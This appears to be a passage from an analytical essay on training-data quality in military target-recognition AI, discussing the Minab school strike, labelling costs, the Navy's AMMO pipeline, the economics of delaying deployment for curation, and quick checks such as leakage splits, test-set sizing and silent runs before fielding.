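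To assess the Israeli systems, outsiders would need the definition of the label, the rejected cases and an independent check of a sample of nominations. Review by someone who sees only a name and a score is no substitute for these.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall had gone up separating the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

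Many people suspected AI at once, because of Maven's prominent part in the campaign. The public evidence points mainly to an old record that nobody had corrected. Most of it comes from officials who spoke anonymously about inquiries that are still secret, but the accounts fit together fairly well:

1. The United States had classified the building as part of a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
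2. Staff looked at the building several times in the years that followed, but nobody updated the database. Its core dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and the replacement is years late.
3. Databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed them in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, as sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of them gave the reason as "expediency".
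4. US Central Command then produced coordinates for the strike from the old intelligence.

A preliminary Pentagon inquiry reached the same broad conclusion in March, that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. People briefed on the inquiry said it was still unclear who had failed to verify the data. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a fuller report in April. A US official told Cohen that releasing it would take more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. As of early July, the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a noteworthy strike. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon still had not published its findings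 by late November.

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that the school was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base as the explanation for the destruction. Its findings are consistent with an accurate missile and an error in the target list. The mission also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

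None of this shows that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a naval building. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers who think the compound was a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list people had built over decades. They say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought it was almost certainly an attack on given coordinates.

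A stale target record is a different fault from bad training data. Training data shapes a model's weights, so an error in it can affect every image the model later processes. A target record describes one place, and people or software look it up when they plan a strike. Correcting the entry for Minab would have removed the school from the list without retraining a model, and even perfect training data would not have helped a planner who trusted the old entry. Stale records could also cause bad training data if someone used the target database to label satellite images, because a picture of a school would then enter the training set as a naval building. Nobody has reported that this happened.

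AI may still have contributed in other ways, such as by Maven ranking the compound highly or moving it through planning faster than people could check it. The Pentagon hasn't publicly answered the more than 120 House Democrats who asked whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. O'Connor writes that media reports have attributed the strike partly to over-reliance on AI. The "expediency" in Cohen's account also suggests that time pressure mattered, but people can hurry without AI, and the commanders reportedly decided for themselves to pass over the warnings. For now, there is good evidence that the old record played a role, AI-driven speed is a plausible contributor, and there is no public evidence of a recognition error.

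Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably have avoided this mistake. The school had a website, and even a scan of Iranian business listings found it. Software could have compared old and new satellite images, or checked each target against public maps, and sent any mismatch to an analyst. This is a good argument for such checks, but the databases already carried warnings that the intelligence was old, and commanders proceeded anyway. They might have proceeded despite another automatic warning too, unless the rules had required someone to resolve it before the strike.

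Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. More recently, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90% and Central Command's civilian-casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times.

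Those cuts also affect what anyone can learn about how reliable AI is. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without assessing the effects of operations that involve AI, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse." The same assessments could correct the archive. If nobody had discovered the school, analysts could have filed the images as a successful attack on a naval building, and a developer might later have treated that as a confirmed label.

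### Which failures come from training data?

The table sorts the cases by how strongly the public evidence connects them to training data. It includes an August 2021 US drone strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified the people it was watching. Lawfare compares that strike with Minab and argues that the presence of AI isn't the main issue in either.

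| Case | Training-data fault? | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force missile experiment | Shown, on a general's account | Several conditions changed at once |
| Maven in snow and bad weather | Suggested | The sensor may not have recorded enough detail |
| Ukrainian drones and camouflaged vehicles | Suggested | The vehicles may be invisible to the camera |
| Minab | No evidence | Old target record and bypassed warnings |
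| Patriot and the Tornado | No | Engineers' classification criteria, firing rules and procedures |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | No evidence | Misidentification by people |

The Israeli systems can't be placed in the table without their labels and rejected cases. The two "suggested" cases could move up or down after a fairly simple experiment. A force could retrain the model on more examples from snow or of camouflaged vehicles, then test it on new footage of the same kind. A large improvement would show that the old training data was at fault, as it did for the Dutch infrared detector, whose score roughly doubled after training on low-flying footage. If the score barely changed, the camera would be the likelier problem.

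Only one case in the table clearly involves a training-data fault, and it comes from a test. That is weak evidence that such faults are rare in the field, because public cases aren't a fair sample. Reporters and investigators can study a destroyed school with satellite images, witnesses and missile fragments. When a detector overlooks a launcher in a tree line, or an operator dismisses the fortieth false alert of a shift, outsiders usually have nothing to find, and often the crew doesn't know of the failure either.

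## What does data curation cost, and what does it buy?

The salaries and months of delay that curation requires are easy to see. Its benefits are mostly failures that never happen, and nobody records that a better-trained detector would have found a missed launcher. A commander who is short of time can therefore easily give the expense and delay too much weight, especially since the best-known figure for curation includes work that a force with an archive wouldn't have to do.

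### Three minutes an image

Liu and colleagues describe the labour behind a target-recognition dataset, ATRNet-STAR, in unusual detail. Eight people spent six months collecting the radar images, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months annotating them. If everyone worked full time, collection took 48 person-months, and annotation and inspection took about 64. At 160 working hours a month, that is a little over three minutes of annotation and inspection for each of the 194,324 images.

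The whole project took nearly two years, much longer than these two stages, because the team also had to plan the programme, hire vehicles and sites, apply for airspace, wait for suitable weather, process the radar data and build the tests. A force with an archive has already collected its data while fighting, so the four months of annotation are a better guide to how long curation would delay it.

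Labelling combat footage could be slower than this, because an analyst may have to search other intelligence to identify a blurred hull, or faster, because tracking software can copy one box across many frames. At three minutes each, the 5 million frames on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform would take about 260,000 hours, or roughly 275 people working for six months. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour for staff with security clearances, the work would cost about $26 million. The true figures could easily be several times higher or lower. A large force would probably have more trouble finding 275 cleared people who can tell a T-62 tank from a T-72 than finding the money.

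### The largest labelling contract

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, buys labels on a much larger scale. In September 2024, NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years, which it called its largest labelling effort to date. It chose Enabled Intelligence, the company that also offers labelled drone footage from Ukraine. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* describes the labels as a foundation for the agency's work on Maven in particular.

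If NGA spent the full amount evenly, it would pay about $100 million a year. But $708 million is only the most it may order, and the contract also supports language processing and automating office work, so nobody can work out a price per label from it. The full bid documents are on a classified site, so outsiders also can't tell what error rate the agency accepts or how much of the money pays for checking.

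NGA awarded the labeling contract in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025), about a year after it invited bids. That wait was roughly three times as long as the annotation of ATRNet-STAR. The agency presumably kept buying labels under older contracts meanwhile, but a unit that needs a new supplier should count the purchasing time as part of its delay. Faster contracting, which Hegseth's memorandum also demands, could save such a unit more time than skipping the label checks.

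### Does infrastructure slow deployment or speed it up?

Part of the cost of curation is infrastructure, such as software that retrieves data from the field, tracks it, and retrains and tests models. Building it takes time at the start but can shorten every later update. The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is a public example.

The Navy's underwater drones look for mines with side-scan sonar, which sends out sound to either side and builds an image of the seabed from the echoes. Recognition software picks out shapes that look like mines. Verdict (2024) reports that in 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, set out to fix models that were inaccurate and slow to adapt. They hired five companies to build parts of a software pipeline. According to DIU's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*, the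 pipeline had to monitor models after deployment, retrieve data from the field, retrain the models quickly and prepare them to run on each drone's hardware. One company supplied software that detects when incoming images start to differ from earlier ones, an early warning of distribution shift.

The Navy demonstrated the new system at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time to update a model fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. A 97% cut leaves about five and a half days.

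The six months that updates used to take seem to have had little to do with careful curation. Doug Beck, a Pentagon official, said that operators of the Lionfish underwater drone used to take the software out of the vehicle and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*). Domino Data Lab, the software company that connects the parts of the AMMO pipeline, adds in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that the Navy had tied software updates to hardware maintenance. AMMO therefore shows how much time a force can save by removing postage and waiting, but it is not evidence that a force must drop checks to move fast.

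Domino also reports larger savings than the Navy and DIU did, with retraining cut from 12 months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. The company doesn't explain how its 12 months relate to the Navy's six, and it has an obvious interest in a slow starting point. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian* (Stone, 2026) reports an example that Domino's chief operating officer gave Reuters. If the Navy had trained drones on Russian mines in the Baltic and then needed them to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz, it could be ready "in a week rather than a year". It is unclear from the example whether the week includes obtaining and labelling the sonar images of Iranian mines that retraining would require.

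None of these accounts gives the models' accuracy before and after. According to gCaptain, a DIU official said the project had helped halve the time it takes to search the seabed for mines. That is closer to what a fleet wants to know, but a search also gets faster if the software reports fewer suspicious shapes, and a missed mine can sink a ship. The share of mines found, alongside the search time, would show whether the new models are better.

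Building the pipeline took about two years, from 2022 until the vendors had their parts running in April 2024. The project then received $16.5 million, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A further contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in April 2026. If each update now arrives nearly six months sooner, four or five updates save as much time as the pipeline took to build. The Navy could keep using its old process while it built the new one, so the two years need not have delayed any model. Such infrastructure speeds up deployment for a force that expects to update its models repeatedly, but it may not be ready in time for a single campaign of a few months.

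A faster training pipeline doesn't fix poor data. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a University of Turku doctoral dissertation by a former naval officer, describes a study of sonar images in which the recognition models failed because the sensor data was poor. Retraining them in six days instead of six months wouldn't have helped. Similar problems recur across the six publications the dissertation draws on. For instance, models that learn tactics by trial and error lack realistic simulators and operational data. Vasankari concludes that the main constraint on military AI is the "data ecosystem", meaning the data together with the expertise, rules and systems that handle it. The evidence comes mostly from research projects, not programmes in service, so it is better evidence of what holds back development than of what fails in combat.

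American officials quoted in GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield* make a similar complaint, but about access. They say the biggest obstacle is giving AI access to the data it needs within a suitably secure environment. Hegseth's orders on data sharing might solve that problem, but they would not improve poor-quality data, such as a blurred sonar image.

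### More images or better ones?

Developers can use an archive to teach a network general features before it learns any task (*pretraining*), to train it on labelled examples, and to test it. These three uses need very different amounts of curation.

The best case for using raw footage is pretraining, which can work without labels. Liu and colleagues compared SARATR-X, which was pretrained on unlabelled radar images, with HiViT, a network of the same design without this radar pretraining. They trained both on the same labelled images.

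| Test | HiViT | SARATR-X | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 vehicle types, 68,091 training images | 86.8% | 96.4% | 9.6 |
| 50 vehicle types, 18,071 training images | 68.0% | 85.2% | 17.2 |
| X band to Ku band | 70.7% | 89.2% | 18.5 |
| New depression angles | 31.4% | 39.9% | 8.5 |
| New azimuths | 22.8% | 26.4% | 3.6 |
| New scenes | 15.8% | 19.5% | 3.7 |

Pretraining helped more in the second row than in the first, which suggests that unlabelled images can partly make up for a shortage of labelled ones. It helped much less with new azimuths and new scenes. In woodland, the hardest of the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 2.7%, slightly below HiViT's 3.8%. A force that pretrained on all its data instead of curating it would still have the gaps in its labelled data.

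The experiment also used pretraining images from public research datasets, which somebody had already selected, so it didn't test learning from a raw archive. The mix was still badly unbalanced, and most of the images showed ships. The experiment shows that a network can learn from unlabeled images, and probably from an unbalanced collection, but not that it can learn as much from thousands of hours of footage of tree lines.

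Labelling more training examples and checking existing labels take time from the same staff. When Liu and colleagues cut the training set for the 50 vehicle types, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each halving of the data lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. As a hypothetical example, suppose each doubling adds five points, and an archive holds 800,000 roughly labelled frames, of which staff have time to check 100,000. The checked set is three doublings smaller, so before counting any benefit from cleaner labels, a model trained on it alone would be 15 points less accurate than one trained on the whole archive. Discarding the unchecked frames makes sense only if the cleaner labels raise accuracy by more than 15 points.

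Scattered labeling errors may not cancel out the benefit of extra frames, because networks tolerate such errors well. If the annotators mostly confused one type of tank with another, the extra frames help much less than a straight-line estimate suggests. They also help less if they come from the same few hundred flights. A developer can still use all the data by training on the roughly labeled frames first and finishing on the checked ones.

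For testing, more rough data is no substitute for correct labels, but a good test set can be small. If the true recall is about 70%, a test on 400 independently chosen targets will measure it to within about 4.5 percentage points, 19 times out of 20:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 0.045.

At three minutes each, labelling 400 targets takes about 20 hours. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many targets. The hardest part is finding 400 that come from separate encounters and have some independent evidence of what they were. Even so, this is far less work than labelling a training archive, and I expect an expert's time to be most useful here, since every later decision about the model depends on the result.

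### Who should pay, and who owns the data?

A company that corrects 100,000 labels in a shared archive pays the whole cost, while its competitors get the same benefit for free. Companies left to themselves will therefore tend to curate too little or keep the results private.

Kot and colleagues propose that defence organisations take over data curation. Their argument starts from the idea that battlefield recordings are a *club good*, the economists' term for something members can share without using it up and outsiders can't access. Recordings are hard to keep exclusive because anyone present on a battlefield can make them, but they lose much of their strategic value if the enemy gets them too, so states restrict access.

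Kot and colleagues want the defence organisation to manage the shared data. It would decide who gets access, pay for collection and curation, set standards for formats and metadata, and audit data quality. Developers would also have to test their products on the shared data before a force adopted them. Ukraine's ministry already does much of this with Avengers Labs. Ukraine keeps the data on one central platform, but Kot and colleagues prefer a federated system, in which each branch looks after its own data under common rules. The people who know the footage then stay responsible for it, and a single breach doesn't expose everything. The drawback is that somebody has to make every branch follow the rules.

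The United States, Britain and NATO have all adopted robustness as a principle for military AI. Kot and colleagues argue that battlefield data makes models more robust, so organisations that accept the principle are committed to making such data available to developers. They don't think this justifies using the data raw, and warn that increasing its scale without protecting its quality would make it less trustworthy. Their claim about robustness is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. The radar results suggest that varied data mainly helps in conditions close to those it covers, so a model trained on jammed flights over Ukraine should cope better with jamming, but not necessarily with jungle terrain.

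Armed forces often don't control the data they would need to manage. Britain's defence ministry has acknowledged that suppliers and other outside parties hold much of its data, which makes the data hard to access and costly to update. The US Defense Innovation Board reported in 2024 that the Pentagon often can't access or manage data from systems it subscribes to or builds with industry. Under American law, the government's data rights generally depend on who paid to develop a product, and the government gets unlimited rights only if it paid for all of the development.

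Curation is harder when a drone company keeps the original recordings, because the force can't have a second annotator check the company's labels, combine the footage with another supplier's, or hand the work to a better competitor. The force has to secure rights to the recordings in the purchase contract, before the drones start flying, because afterwards the company can charge whatever it wants.

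Companies object that they have invested heavily in their data and models, and would invest less if a government could pass the results to rivals. Kot and colleagues answer that each company would gain access to everyone else's data in return, and that the state would pay for the curation. This is a good offer for a start-up with no combat footage, but less so for an established supplier that wins contracts because of its private archive. A force would probably have to pay such suppliers to share their data or require them to.

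Kot and colleagues reviewed the policies of NATO and of several NATO and Five Eyes countries, and found that only Germany, Britain and the United States had published any policy to control battlefield data. Only the American policy covered the use of that data in developing AI. Kot and colleagues accept that public curation would be expensive in the short run but expect the benefits to outweigh the costs in the medium term. They give no figures, and whether the benefits outweigh the costs for a particular system depends on how long it will remain in use.

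### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose a recognition system would be useful for *T* months from today, and curating its training data would take *D* of those months. Let *u* be the system's net value per month without curation and *c* its net value per month with it. Net value here means the benefits minus the harms and running costs, compared with what the force would do without the system. Fielding the system now gives a total of *uT*. Waiting gives *c*(*T* − *D*). If *u* is positive, waiting pays when

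*c*/*u* > *T*/(*T* − *D*).

If a system has 24 useful months and curation takes six of them, the curated system must be worth at least 24/18, or 1.33, times as much per month. The next table gives this factor for other cases.

| Useful life from today | One month of curation | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.14 | 4.00 | never |
| 12 months | 1.09 | 2.00 | never |
| 24 months | 1.04 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
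| 60 months | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

A month of curation is easy to justify in every row of the table. Six months is easy to justify for a system that will be used for years, but very hard to justify for one that will soon be obsolete.

The same formula gives the longest delay worth accepting, *T*(1 − *u*/*c*). Training with carefully checked images from low-flying drones roughly doubled the score of Eker and colleagues' infrared detector on footage from such drones. If value rose in proportion to the score, a force with 24 useful months could wait up to about a year for that improvement. In Shaya's radar experiment, removing the background raised accuracy on new ground by about a third, which would justify a delay of about six months. In practice, value won't rise in proportion to the score. Operators may ignore a detector until it reaches a certain standard, in which case doubling a very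 low score adds no value.

#### When the value is negative

The value of a system also depends on its job. Suppose the hypothetical system that reported 60 real targets and 297 false ones in changed conditions does so every month, and that curation would bring it back to 90 real targets and 99 false ones, which is possible only if the archive has suitable images. Each real target adds 10 units of value. When an analyst uses the system to search footage, a false alert wastes a little time and subtracts 1 unit. When the system guides strikes, a false alert subtracts 5 units on average, because a few false alerts lead to an attack on the wrong vehicle.

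| Use | Net value per month, uncurated | Net value per month, curated |
|---|---|---|
| Searching footage | 600 − 297 = 303 | 900 − 99 = 801 |
| Guiding strikes | 600 − 1,485 = −885 | 900 − 495 = 405 |

For searching, the curated system is worth 2.6 times as much as the uncurated one, so waiting six of the 24 months for it is worthwhile. For strikes, the rule about ratios no longer applies, because the uncurated system does more harm than good every month. Fielding it for 24 months would do 21,240 units of net harm, compared with zero for not fielding it. Urgency doesn't justify fielding such a system, because having it sooner only adds months of harm. If the curated version also had a negative value, the force should give up that use altogether.

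Measuring civilian deaths and wasted minutes on the same scale is crude, and some people will reject it outright. The law of war also forbids certain attacks however useful they might be. But the comparison makes clear that the case for speed rests on the assumption that an imperfect system is better than none, which has to be shown for each use.

#### When the enemy adapts

An enemy that keeps changing its vehicles shortens *T*. If the useful life falls from 24 months to eight, the factor for six months of curation rises from 1.33 to 4, and few improvements are that large. With only one month of curation, the factor drops to 1.14. Rapid adaptation is therefore a strong argument against long curation projects but a fairly weak one against short projects, and it makes a pipeline like AMMO's more valuable.

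The calculation changes if the enemy adapts *because* it has encountered the system. Suppose any version works for 12 months from the day it enters service. Delay then doesn't shorten its useful life, so a better version provides more total benefit, though the force has to do without it for longer. Fielding a weak version early could also teach the enemy how to beat the better one.

Clean data also stays useful longer than the model trained on it. New camouflage, for example, may make a detector obsolete while most of the checked labels it was trained on remain correct. If three successive models use those labels, the delay from checking them should be divided among all three.

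The formula gives every month equal weight, which is often wrong in war. When the United States began clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the disruption to shipping was already threatening the world economy, so help in the first months was presumably worth far more than help a year later. If half of a system's total value over 24 months falls in the first six, waiting six months for curation loses that half, and the curated version must be worth twice as much per month as the uncurated one over the remaining 18 to make up the loss.

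#### When the force can start small

A force can also use the uncurated system for some tasks while curation goes on. If this limited use is worth *w* a month, the total becomes *wD* + *c*(*T* − *D*), and the plan beats full, uncurated use when

*c*/*u* > (*T* − *wD*/*u*)/(*T* − *D*).

With the same 24 and six months, and limited use worth half as much as full use, the factor falls from 1.33 to 21/18, or 1.17. If the force uses the system fully from the first day and replaces it when the better version is ready, the factor is 1, and any improvement worth the cost of the labour justifies curation. For a system with a positive value, the harder question may be whether anyone will keep curating once the first version is in service and the deadline has passed.

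The strike system in the example gains even more from a limited start. Six months of searching footage are worth 1,818 units, and 18 months of guiding strikes with the curated version are worth 7,290, so the force gains 9,108 units instead of losing 21,240. This works only if the limits hold, and an operator who has a list of likely targets and a loaded drone will be tempted to use the list to guide strikes.

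Early use can also speed up curation. Vasankari recommends ways for operators to give feedback and annotate data as they work. Each false alert they reject could become a corrected label, but someone still has to check a sample of the footage that produced no alerts for missed targets.

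## Which checks are possible before a near deadline?

A force that can't spare a month for curation can still find some serious faults within days. The table lists the main checks in order of how long they take. The times are rough estimates for an archive that already has bounding boxes, class names and some metadata.

| When | Check | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Remove duplicates | Test images the model has already seen | Different images of the same scene |
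| Hours | Split by flight and place | Scores inflated by memorised scenes | Conditions absent from the whole archive |
| Hours | Record each file's source | Altered files, the rest of a bad batch | Staged scenes, honest mistakes |
| Hours | Count classes by place and sensor | Uneven coverage, likely background clues | Clues that nobody recorded |
| Days | Train on background only and vehicle only | Backgrounds that give away the answer | Wrong labels |
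| Days | Relabel suspicious examples | Overlooked vehicles, scattered slips | Mistakes the model shares with annotators |
| Days | Build a trusted test set | Poor performance in the conditions it covers | Backdoors, untested conditions |
| At release | Restrict use, refer unfamiliar angles | Errors in known gaps | Errors in gaps nobody noticed |
| After release | Run silently, monitor, keep the old model | Failures in real conditions | Faults that both models share |

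### The first few hours

The most urgent job is to set aside some complete flights for testing, all from places that appear nowhere else in the data. A flight can no longer provide an independent test once a developer has used it to train a model or choose a detection threshold.

Software can find exact copies quickly by comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from each file's contents. Recompressing a video changes its hash completely, so developers also need a *perceptual hash*, which stays nearly the same when an image is resized or recompressed. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using perceptual hashes to find overlaps between training and test images in driving data. The search also exposes some labelling errors, because if the same vehicle has different labels in two copies of a frame, at least one label is wrong.

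If there is time for only one of these jobs, splitting by place probably matters more than removing duplicates. Once Venkat and Anjali held out whole locations in their mountain search images, the duplicates changed their results by less than a point. They also found that location codes appearing only in the published test set were other names for training locations. A military archive could have the same problem if one crew logs a village under its Ukrainian name and another under its Russian name, so it is safer to split by coordinates than by place names.

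Specialists can easily overlook data leakage. Some engineers interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) blamed it on random splits of pooled images, such as 70% for training and 30% for validation, while colleagues in design and verification had never come across a case. Leakage also inflates scores more on some tasks than on others. In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), the score for telling two drone models apart by their radio signals fell from 0.74 to 0.46, on a scale of 0 to 1, when all segments of a recording were kept together in either the training set or the test set. The score for detecting whether a drone was present barely changed, although some leakage remained in that test.

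Where an archive has lost its flight records, Patil and colleagues offer a substitute:

1. A general-purpose vision network converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its content.
2. A program links images whose lists are very similar.
3. Images that connect through these links, even indirectly, form a group.
4. The program assigns whole groups to training or validation and keeps the mix of classes similar on both sides.

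On the drone images of VisDrone, this grouping removed 98.5% of the leakage that a random split produced. On photographs of wheat fields, the groups matched the regions where the pictures were taken, although the program had no location data. If the program links images too readily, chains of similar pictures can join most of the archive into one group. It may also fail to link summer and winter footage of the same village, which can then end up on both sides of the split.

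A record of sources should start the same day. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommend a signed log that users can add to but not rewrite, a hash for every file, and a digital signature from anyone who changes a file. A hash taken today can reveal only later tampering. For older files, staff can at least record which unit and server each file came from and which contractor or tool labelled it, and enter "unknown" where nobody remembers.

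Counting classes by place and sensor takes little more than a spreadsheet, but the counts should be of flights, since one long flight can supply thousands of frames. Suppose 100 flights, each showing one type of vehicle, divide like this:

| | Howitzer flights | Truck flights |
|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 45 | 5 |
| Camera B | 15 | 35 |

Always guessing "howitzer" would be right for 60 flights. Guessing from the camera alone, with "howitzer" for A and "truck" for B, would be right for 80, so the camera is a strong clue. The developer can drop some flights to balance the table or, if that would leave too few, make sure the test includes howitzers filmed with camera B.

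### The next few days

Repeating Shaya's background-only and vehicle-only training can reveal clues that won't appear in any spreadsheet, such as ground that one encoder has made brighter. It helps to test the background-only network on held-out flights from both familiar and new places. If it does well only in familiar places, it has probably learned to recognize them. If it does well in both, the clue could be a sensible one, such as tree lines where guns tend to be placed, or a camera fault throughout the archive. Someone has to look at the images to find out which.

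Staff can look for wrong labels by reviewing a detector's reports that match no label, starting with the most confident. This ranking did best in the tests by Penquitt and colleagues. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, reviewers would find 62% of the labelling errors and look at fewer than two reports for each error found. In Cityscapes, a similar set, they would find 44% and look at nearly four reports per error. Reviewing every unmatched report would find almost all the errors, but reviewers would have to look at 56 reports per error in KITTI and 67 in Cityscapes.

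Those results came from a general-purpose detector. A detector trained only on the archive may miss the same vehicles that the archive's annotators overlooked, and so fail to flag the missing labels. Relabelling is therefore a good use of two or three days, but it doesn't show that the remaining labels are correct.

The trusted test set needs a higher standard. Two analysts should label each example without seeing the archive's label or the model's answer, and they need evidence beyond the image, such as a second sensor, a photograph from the ground or a recovered wreck. They also need to search each frame more than once. Even after Penquitt and colleagues put their four datasets through three rounds of searching, expert reviewers found that 4% to 12% of visible objects were still missing from the labels.

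### How many test examples are enough?

Suppose a system's true false-alarm rate is 1%. The chance that it raises no false alarm on *n* independent non-targets is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% when *n* reaches 299. A system with a rate of 1% or more would therefore pass such a test less than one time in 20. If 299 non-targets produce no false alarms, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For any limit *r*, the number needed is

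*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3/*r*.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) applies this "rule of three" to detectors for self-driving cars. The next table extends it to a test with one false alarm.

| Rate to rule out | Non-targets needed with no false alarms | With one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
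| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Testers can often reject a bad system much sooner than they can show that a good one meets the limit. If three of the first 20 non-targets cause false alarms, the tester can stop, because a system with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce that many only about once in 1,000 such tests. An afternoon of testing can therefore keep a poor model out of service, even when the deadline leaves no time for a longer test.

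The independence requirement is hard to meet. At 30 frames a second, ten seconds of video give 300 frames, but if they all show one haystack, the test shows only that the detector doesn't mistake that haystack for a tank. Patel and Jung had 6,019 frames from a driving dataset, but the frames came from only 150 scenes. When they counted scenes instead of frames, they couldn't show that any threshold met a 1% limit. Only 24 of the scenes were daytime scenes in rain, and rain needed its own 299 independent examples.

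The non-targets should also resemble those the system will encounter. Testing only on empty fields will make the detector look better than it is, and testing only on wrecks and decoys will make it look worse, though wrecks and decoys are more useful for finding faults. Recall needs a separate test on real targets, because a detector that never reports anything has no false alarms.

### Limits to set at release

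The flight counts and test results give some evidence of where the system works. A force can use them to draw up a short list of permitted cameras, altitudes, seasons, terrain types and vehicle types, and prohibit or restrict everything else.

A detection threshold belongs on that list too, since it may not work elsewhere. When Venkat and Anjali set thresholds for a standard detector at one location and used them at others, it raised 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as they had aimed for. Patel and Jung chose a threshold in clear weather and kept it for rain. The average share of wrong reports among those the system accepted rose from about 9% to 17%, even though its uncertainty scores were no worse at separating right answers from wrong ones by a standard measure. Setting a very strict threshold everywhere can reject most correct detections. The thresholds that kept to a 1% limit after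 conditions changed let through at most 29% of them.

Viewing angle is easier to control, because the software usually has that information. Under Shaya's rule, an image goes to an analyst when its depression angle is far from every training angle for a vehicle type it might show.

The rule works only if the software checks more than the type the network reports. When ten of Shaya's 40 vehicle types had no training images at 60°, the network labelled 89.5% of their test images at that angle as one of the other 30 types. Software that checked only the reported type would find no gap and let all those mistakes through. It would refer the other 10.5%, most of which the network had identified correctly.

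If the software instead checks all 40 types, every image taken at 60° goes to an analyst, because ten types have a gap at that angle. A workable compromise might be to refer an image only when a type with a gap is plausible in that area and confusing it with something else would matter, as with an air defence system. The force also needs enough analysts. Reviewing 2,000 images a day at a minute each would take more than four people working eight-hour shifts.

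Shaya's data isn't enough to set the exact cut-off, because the angles were 15° apart and the vehicles were civilian. The limit should probably be tighter at steep angles, where accuracy fell fastest. The rule also doesn't cover a missing side view, because the software has the sensor's position but not the direction the vehicle is facing.

### Running the system before relying on it

In the first days of service, the system can process live video while crews work as before, without seeing its output. Reviewers then compare its reports with the crews'. Vehicles that crews found and the system didn't are missed targets, and the system's extra reports are either false alarms or vehicles the crews missed.

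A case from civilian search and rescue shows why a silent run is worth doing. Venkat and Anjali recount how Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from a search for a missing woman. The detector had 84% recall and 79% precision on a mountain search dataset, but on these frames it produced no useful lead, overlooked members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. A rescue team using it live would have discovered these failures during the search. However, a silent run in one week of July doesn't test the detector on snow, and no silent run tests how operators will behave once the alerts are on their screens.

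Once operators start to use the output, each log entry should include the model version, sensor, angle, alert and operator's decision. Operators' corrections can be wrong too, so a second person should check them before they become training labels. *AI Data Security* calls for verification every time new data or user feedback enters a model. Whitty (2022), a US Marine officer, compares this in *The Battle with Data* to the way pilots must requalify on their aircraft. Whitty wants testers to compare each retrained model's performance with its past performance, since a drop may mean that someone has compromised the data. Whitty concedes, however, that such upkeep may be hard in the limited time available during battlefield operations.

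Some warning signs are visible without labels, such as a sudden change in image brightness, alerts per flight hour or the mix of reported types. The agencies advise that slow changes usually indicate drift in the data, while abrupt ones more likely indicate an attack. That advice may suit an office network, but on a battlefield the first snow, a new camera or striped trucks can also cause abrupt changes. An attacker can also work slowly, and a backdoor may not change the monitored figures until someone uses it. An abrupt change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence of its cause.

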